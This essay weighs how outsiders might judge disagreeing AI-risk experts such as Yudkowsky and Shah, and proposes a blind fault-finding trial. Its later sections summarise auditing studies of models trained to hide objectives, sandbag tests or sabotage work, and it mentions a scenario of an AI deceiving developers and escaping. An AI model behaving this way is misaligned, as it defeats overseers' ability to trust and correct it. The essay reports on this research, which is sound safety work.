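Language models turned out to be the main route to more capable AI. Since 2024, companies have trained them to reason at length in writing before answering, and by April 2026 the reviewer of the list found them much better at security research than he or she was. Shah's expectation looks better than Yudkowsky's here, and because the two had disagreed beforehand, this is more informative to an outsider than the evidence on point 27.

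Yudkowsky has a partial defence. He had said that his predictions might not hold if developers made even fairly small changes to the design, and companies now reward models for succeeding at tasks as well as training them to imitate. As a commenter on the 2026 review pointed out, such models are no longer pure imitators, and point 32 is about pure imitation. The point could therefore still be correct as worded, but someone who relied on Yudkowsky's view in 2021 would have watched the wrong kind of system.

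### Neptune and calculus

Yudkowsky denies that we should expect all good theories to make striking predictions in advance. He said this when Richard Ngo asked what Yudkowsky's account of goal-directed thinking had successfully predicted. On that account, any system able to carry out very ambitious plans will reason about consequences in much the same way and tend to remove whatever obstructs it. Rob Bensinger later quoted Yudkowsky's comments at the start of the conversation with Shah.

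Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was conflating two kinds of theory. Newton's theory of gravity was a claim about the physical world, and astronomers used it to predict where they would find Neptune. Probability theory is a tool for organising what people know, and nobody thinks less of it for not having led to such a discovery. Someone checking Newton's work should have asked how he knew that his mathematics fitted the planets, rather than asking for an impressive object that calculus had produced.

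Ngo accepted that nobody needed to test calculus against advance predictions, because Newton had made it so clear how to apply it. He didn't think Yudkowsky had done the same for his own idea. Other people didn't have that idea in their heads, so when Yudkowsky said that something followed from it, they were like someone hearing the financier George Soros say that an event followed from his theory of markets. Ngo wanted advance predictions to tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. He was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what people should believe if they didn't have time to absorb those intuitions.

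John Wentworth tried to supply a prediction about bacteria, which can often turn one chemical into another and back again, depending on which is scarce. If the cycle uses up energy, a bacterium that manages its resources well shouldn't run both directions at once. More generally, he predicted that biologists could assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses reactions that turn more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. If they found an exception, he would expect the cell to be getting some benefit they had overlooked. If they looked for that benefit and there was none, he would count it as a big strike against the theory.

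This is a real prediction, and it shows that the mathematics of efficient choice can apply to things nobody would call intelligent. But even if it held for every bacterium, it would be very little evidence about whether a trained AI will resist correction.

Yudkowsky's distinction is sound, but it exempts less of the list from being judged by predictions than he needs. The mathematics of rational choice is like calculus, which makes no predictions about the world by itself. But the list also claims that training will fail to give an AI the goal its makers intended, and that its obedience will break down as it grows more capable. These claims are about what particular machines will do, so they should yield predictions, as Newton's theory of gravity did when he used calculus to work out where the planets would be.

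### A bet nobody could collect

Yudkowsky told Shah that optimists were like people starting their first company, and that experience would normally turn them into pessimists. Shah offered to bet on this because it sounded like a prediction about what people would soon believe. Yudkowsky answered that the experience "kills everyone" and asked how they could bet on that. Shah withdrew the offer. He had wanted to bet that alignment researchers would not grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail, but they could not bet on this if the only failure that counted was the one that killed everyone.

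The same problem distorts any record of such forecasts. People can only score a prediction of human extinction if it fails, so the record would look equally bad whether the forecaster's judgment was good or poor. Garfinkel's example partly avoids this problem, because Yudkowsky's early forecast also implied that dangerous nanotechnology would exist by about 2010, and it didn't.

Good results in the meantime may not be reassuring either. One commenter on the 2026 review suggested that the danger might stay near zero for years while AI steadily improves, then rise quickly once a system can deceive its developers and escape. On that view, both sides expect a long run of harmless models, so such a run isn't evidence for either.

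But Yudkowsky told Shah that the researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer at Dartmouth in the 1950s had learned from failing that the problem was harder than they thought, though not how to solve it. If failures can teach people that much, he and Shah could have bet on something smaller, such as whether a named group of researchers would be more pessimistic in five years, or whether a particular training method would stop working on the next generation of models.

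Yudkowsky has occasionally made forecasts of this size. In September 2022 he set up a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers will understand any useful pattern inside a large language model with a meaning that would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. According to a commenter on the review, his trades lowered the probability to 25%. The commenter thought the forecast would be hard to score, because "no" could mean either that researchers still can't see what these systems are thinking, as Yudkowsky says in the list, or that they looked inside and found only ideas that people already had.

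## Could blind scoring or planted flaws provide an outside check?

Forecasts show who expected the right events, but the generation test is about who can find dangers. A closer check would be to give researchers something flawed and see who finds the flaw. The result need not depend on whether the pessimists are right about AI, because someone could plant the flaw and so know the correct answer in advance, or judges could score the answers without knowing who wrote them.

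### How an outsider can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Scientists often judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, and Yudkowsky judges alignment researchers in the same way. Laypeople can't do this, because they have no opinions on the subject that they trust. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence they might use instead: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests, and past record.

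A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises but may notice that one expert answers every objection while another has no replies. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though not conclusive. He is more wary of quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing much. Yudkowsky's claim in point 42 that he can "instantly" point out the holes in any plan therefore gives an outsider only weak evidence of expertise. It would be better evidence if the plan's proponents tried to answer him and failed.

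Credentials have much in common with the generation test. Goldman assumes that established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and believe the facts that the authorities consider fundamental. Once outsiders have confirmed that some experts succeed, they can also trust the people those experts train, but alignment has no experts whose success has been confirmed in this way.

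Counting the experts who agree helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and shows that their agreement adds no evidence. Suppose one researcher's belief in the list triples the odds that the list is right. A colleague's agreement doesn't raise the odds further if the colleague would agree 80% of the time whether the list is right or wrong. But if the colleague checks the arguments, and would agree 80% of the time when the list is right and 40% when it is wrong, agreement doubles the tripled odds.

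Goldman, discussing interests, cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A funder has reason to be careful with both sides in alignment, because some optimists work for companies that sell AI and MIRI raises money to campaign against building it.

Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and check. Someone who knows nothing about engines can also see that a mechanic's repair worked. In alignment, few predictions can be checked yet, and those are hard to score. A record of finding faults might accumulate faster.

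### Breaking other people's ciphers

Cryptographers already rely on such records. Schneier wrote in *Crypto-Gram* (1998) that he saw about two new ciphers from amateurs every week and that hardly any were likely to be secure. He advised aspiring designers to start by attacking ciphers that others had already broken, "without peeking at the answers", and then to break something new and publish the result. A newcomer can earn a reputation this way.

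Schneier also tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer the same cipher with small repairs. The cryptographer broke each version, and eventually put three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack on the cipher. He told the amateur to read one and not to come back until he had found the other two. This is a generation test, and the examiner wrote the answer key, but it isn't circular because anybody could open an envelope and try the attack.

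Success in breaking things also corrects people's opinions of themselves. In a comment on Schneier's post *Schneier's Law*, a reader quoted Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann invented an encryption scheme he thought was brilliant. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a simple homework exercise in breaking ciphers.

Even in cryptography, a review can prove that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours that the client had paid for, and he went away happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off, because the cipher's flaws were now harder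 to see.

The practice works in alignment when a proposal is precise enough for someone to demonstrate the flaw, as Nick Hay did with AIXI. It fails when the supposed flaw would appear only in a superintelligence, because the envelope would then contain an argument rather than a demonstration, and the two camps would disagree about whether the attack works.

### Scoring a judge without an answer key

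Many experts do work that has no answer key, such as grading essays or sentencing criminals. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index scores them on whether they respond differently to different cases and consistently when a case is repeated, both of which anybody can observe. It divides the variation between judgments of different cases by the variation between repeated judgments of the same case.

Suppose an examiner rates four difficulties for centrality, giving them 9, 7, 3 and 1 out of ten. A month later, the examiner rates the same four, reworded, and gives 8, 7, 4 and 1. With variance as the measure of variation, the index is 92. Another examiner starts with the same ratings but gives 3, 6, 8 and 5 the second time, so the index is about 0.5. The second examiner is too inconsistent to be allowed to mark researchers' answers, whoever is right about AI.

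Although a low score on the index can disqualify an examiner, a high score doesn't show that the examiner is right. Someone who gave ten to every difficulty that involved deception and one to everything else would be perfectly consistent, but could still be wrong about what matters. The index would still be worth applying to Yudkowsky's verdict that Evan Hubinger's five difficulties were less central than his own. If Yudkowsky rated all the difficulties again without knowing who wrote each one, and his ratings changed a lot, his first verdict would deserve little weight.

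### Models with planted flaws

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a test with a definite answer. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. That team's failure may reflect its lack of access more than its skill, so comparing people requires giving them the same access.

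People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, and there aren't enough expert auditors to run it many times with new ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes how AI agents played it instead. An agent working under realistic conditions found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick to their early guesses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

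Sheshadri and Ewart's benchmark offers far more puzzles, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. Another AI decided whether any were right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only talk to the models, and 58% with the best additional tool.

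Investigators often missed a behaviour even when they had good evidence of it. One model became peppier as a conversation went on, and some investigators had summaries that described its rising enthusiasm directly, but they mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. This modestly supports Yudkowsky's view that noticing a problem takes a different ability from understanding it once somebody has explained it. The support is only modest because the investigators were AI systems looking for fairly small quirks, while his claim is about human researchers and lethal difficulties.

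The ten guesses carried no penalty for being wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a stricter game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to conceal an ability. One team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless, and could make the harmless ones look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. To win, the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless one was, and a referee had to find their evidence clear.

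The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrongly accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. If the referee had ignored false alarms, the investigators' first attempt would have looked much better, because they caught one of the two sandbaggers. The generation test has the same weakness when an examiner counts the real dangers people name but ignores the imaginary ones.

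An easier game had a very different result. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test on five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. Working with an AI agent, Bowman correctly judged whether each of the five was a saboteur within two hours. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman caught the other two by reading the conversations the agent had rated most worrying.

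These success rates depend mostly on how well somebody hid the flaw, so they are weak evidence of an investigator's ability. If forty researchers examined the same models, differences in their results would be better evidence. Markers wouldn't have to decide whether Yudkowsky is right about AI, so an optimist could outscore the pessimists.

A contest to find planted flaws would not test whether researchers can judge which flaws are central, because the people who plant a flaw have already decided that it is the one worth finding. Anthropic also warns that planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that arise in real models.

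### Does the skill carry over to slower problems?

Pessimists can object to this kind of contest by citing point 40 of MIRI's copy of the list, where Yudkowsky doubts that people who excel with quick feedback would do as well without it. Auditors learn the answer when a game ends and can practise on other models, but researchers can't practise aligning a superintelligence this way.

The objection also applies when the researcher is an AI. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic describes how its model Claude trained other models to do better on public alignment benchmarks, and says that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". A good benchmark result shows that Claude can reduce a fault somebody already knows how to measure, but not that it would notice a fault for which nobody has written a benchmark.

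Researchers could collect evidence on whether the skill carries over. They could compare how well alignment researchers do in auditing games with how often the flaws they pointed out in real proposals later proved genuine. If the same people did well at both, the objection would be much weaker. This would be difficult because the field is small. A correlation of 0.5 among ten researchers would be compatible with a true value from about -0.2 to 0.9. With thirty researchers, the range would be about 0.2 to 0.7.

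An experiment could also vary how soon auditors get feedback. Each auditor would examine one series of models and hear the answer after each, then examine another series and hear nothing for a year. If the auditors who did best with quick answers fell behind without them, Yudkowsky's warning would look right. If the auditors' ranking stayed much the same, the warning would look weaker, though a year's delay is very different from a problem in which the first serious failure kills everyone.

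The objection applies to Yudkowsky too. If success on problems with clear answers is weak evidence of ability on problems without them, he can't use such successes to show his own ability. Outsiders would have to judge everyone, including him, by arguments they may not be able to follow.

### Two camps that talked for weeks

The camps might be able to settle their differences by talking. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that exposed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to study their own dispute.

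The Forecasting Research Institute published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in March 2024. The concerned group were specialists, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, who put it at 0.12%. Together the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

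Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of AI doing humanity very severe harm and the concerned group 40%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the study, refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

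The result fits both the pessimist's possible explanation, that the sceptics heard the difficulties and still failed to grasp them, and the sceptic's, that the arguments were weak. It is also weak evidence about Yudkowsky's disagreement with Paul Christiano, since most of the sceptics were not alignment researchers and nobody scored the participants on finding flaws. But participants whose estimates stayed more than a hundredfold apart still agreed on which questions to ask and what would count as an answer, which is all the agreement a fair trial of the generation test would need.

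### A blind trial

Such a trial would begin with an alignment proposal that nobody outside the team that wrote it had seen. The proposal would need enough detail for a reader to work out what the proposed system would do. Almost everyone in the field has already read Yudkowsky's list of dangers, but he has written no list of this proposal's flaws, so nobody could have learned the answers from him.

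Forty people might enter, including some from computer security who had never studied alignment. Each would first record which of the main writings on AI risk they had read and how likely they thought AI was to kill everyone. They would then have eight hours to list the proposal's flaws and explain how each would make it fail. Yudkowsky and Christiano could enter on the same terms.

Before anyone read the answers, the organisers would publish a one-way hash of each, a scrambled form like those used to protect passwords. Anyone could later use it to check that the entrants had not changed a word. Readers had no such assurance about Yudkowsky's own answer in the informal trials of 2022. An editor would also remove the names and rewrite every flaw in the same plain style, because many people in the field would recognise Yudkowsky's writing.

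The organisers would also have to settle in advance when two answers describe the same flaw. They might require both answers to name the same cause and the same way of failing, and practise on older cases, such as the passages that Hubinger compared with Yudkowsky's points. They would also need to define a central flaw, perhaps as one that the proposal's authors could repair only by giving up a main part of their plan.

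Three scorers from each camp would rate every flaw, and the organisers would publish the two camps' ratings separately. A flaw that both camps thought serious would count the most. Where the camps disagreed, readers could see which entrants' marks depended on a particular view of AI.

Finally, entrants would earn credit if somebody later demonstrated a flaw they had described. They would give a probability for each flaw they thought more likely than not to appear within three years, and their score for that flaw would be 0.25 minus the square of their error. Someone who was 90% confident would gain 0.24 if the flaw appeared and lose 0.56 if it didn't. A careful researcher who named eight flaws with that confidence, and was right about seven, would finish with about 1.1 points. A crank who named a hundred with the same confidence, and was right about ten, would finish with about -48. The organisers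 would have to pay a team to look for every flaw, or a correct warning might lose points only because nobody had tested it.

| Feature of the trial | Objection it addresses | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished proposal, with a record of prior reading | Definition | Nobody can pass by having written, or memorised, Yudkowsky's list |
| Sealed answers without names | The judge | Scorers can't favour a reputation, and nobody can revise an answer after seeing the others |
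| Scorers from both camps | The judge | Neither camp decides alone who is competent |
| Matching and centrality standards fixed beforehand | One-way evidence | Nobody can decide afterwards that an unwelcome answer was beside the point |
| Credit for flaws that somebody later demonstrates | The judge, one-way evidence | Events can overrule the scorers, and pessimists can lose points |
| Entrants' views on extinction recorded at the start | Apparent consensus | Readers can see what the best fault-finders believe, without having chosen them for believing it |

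The trial would also be fairer to Alex Turner, who thinks the list's questions are confused. He would only have to say where a particular plan would go wrong, and he wouldn't have to use Yudkowsky's terms.

The check would not take very much work. Forty entrants would spend 320 hours between them. If each named eight flaws, and six scorers each spent five minutes on every flaw, scoring would take another 160 hours. The total of 480 hours is twice what the investigators spent on the sandbagging game, though the demonstrations would take more time.

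The largest remaining weakness is that a team can demonstrate only flaws that appear in systems weak enough to test safely, and the dangers Yudkowsky cares about most may not appear in them. A pessimist might correctly predict that a plan would fail with a superintelligent system and get no credit for it within three years. The organisers could reduce this problem by asking entrants to name an early sign of each such flaw. If an entrant couldn't name one, the organisers would have to rely on the scorers' ratings of the flaw, which would probably differ greatly between the two camps.

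### Could an AI take the test?

Language models could enter the trial too, but none trained on Yudkowsky's list could take the original test. The list has been on the public web since 2022, along with many replies. If a model trained on that material writes out 43 dangers, it may only be repeating its training data.

The model's answers would be more informative if the proposal were unpublished. Like most human entrants, the model would have learned the general kinds of danger from other people, but it would still have to find them in a plan it had never seen. The organisers could also use its score as a baseline for the human entrants. If a model that had merely learned the list did as well as the best researchers, finding flaws in that proposal might take little more than applying the list carefully, and the researchers' high marks would be poor evidence of the rare ability that Yudkowsky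 describes. If some people consistently found serious flaws that the model missed, he would have better evidence that such an ability exists, and the organisers would know who had it.
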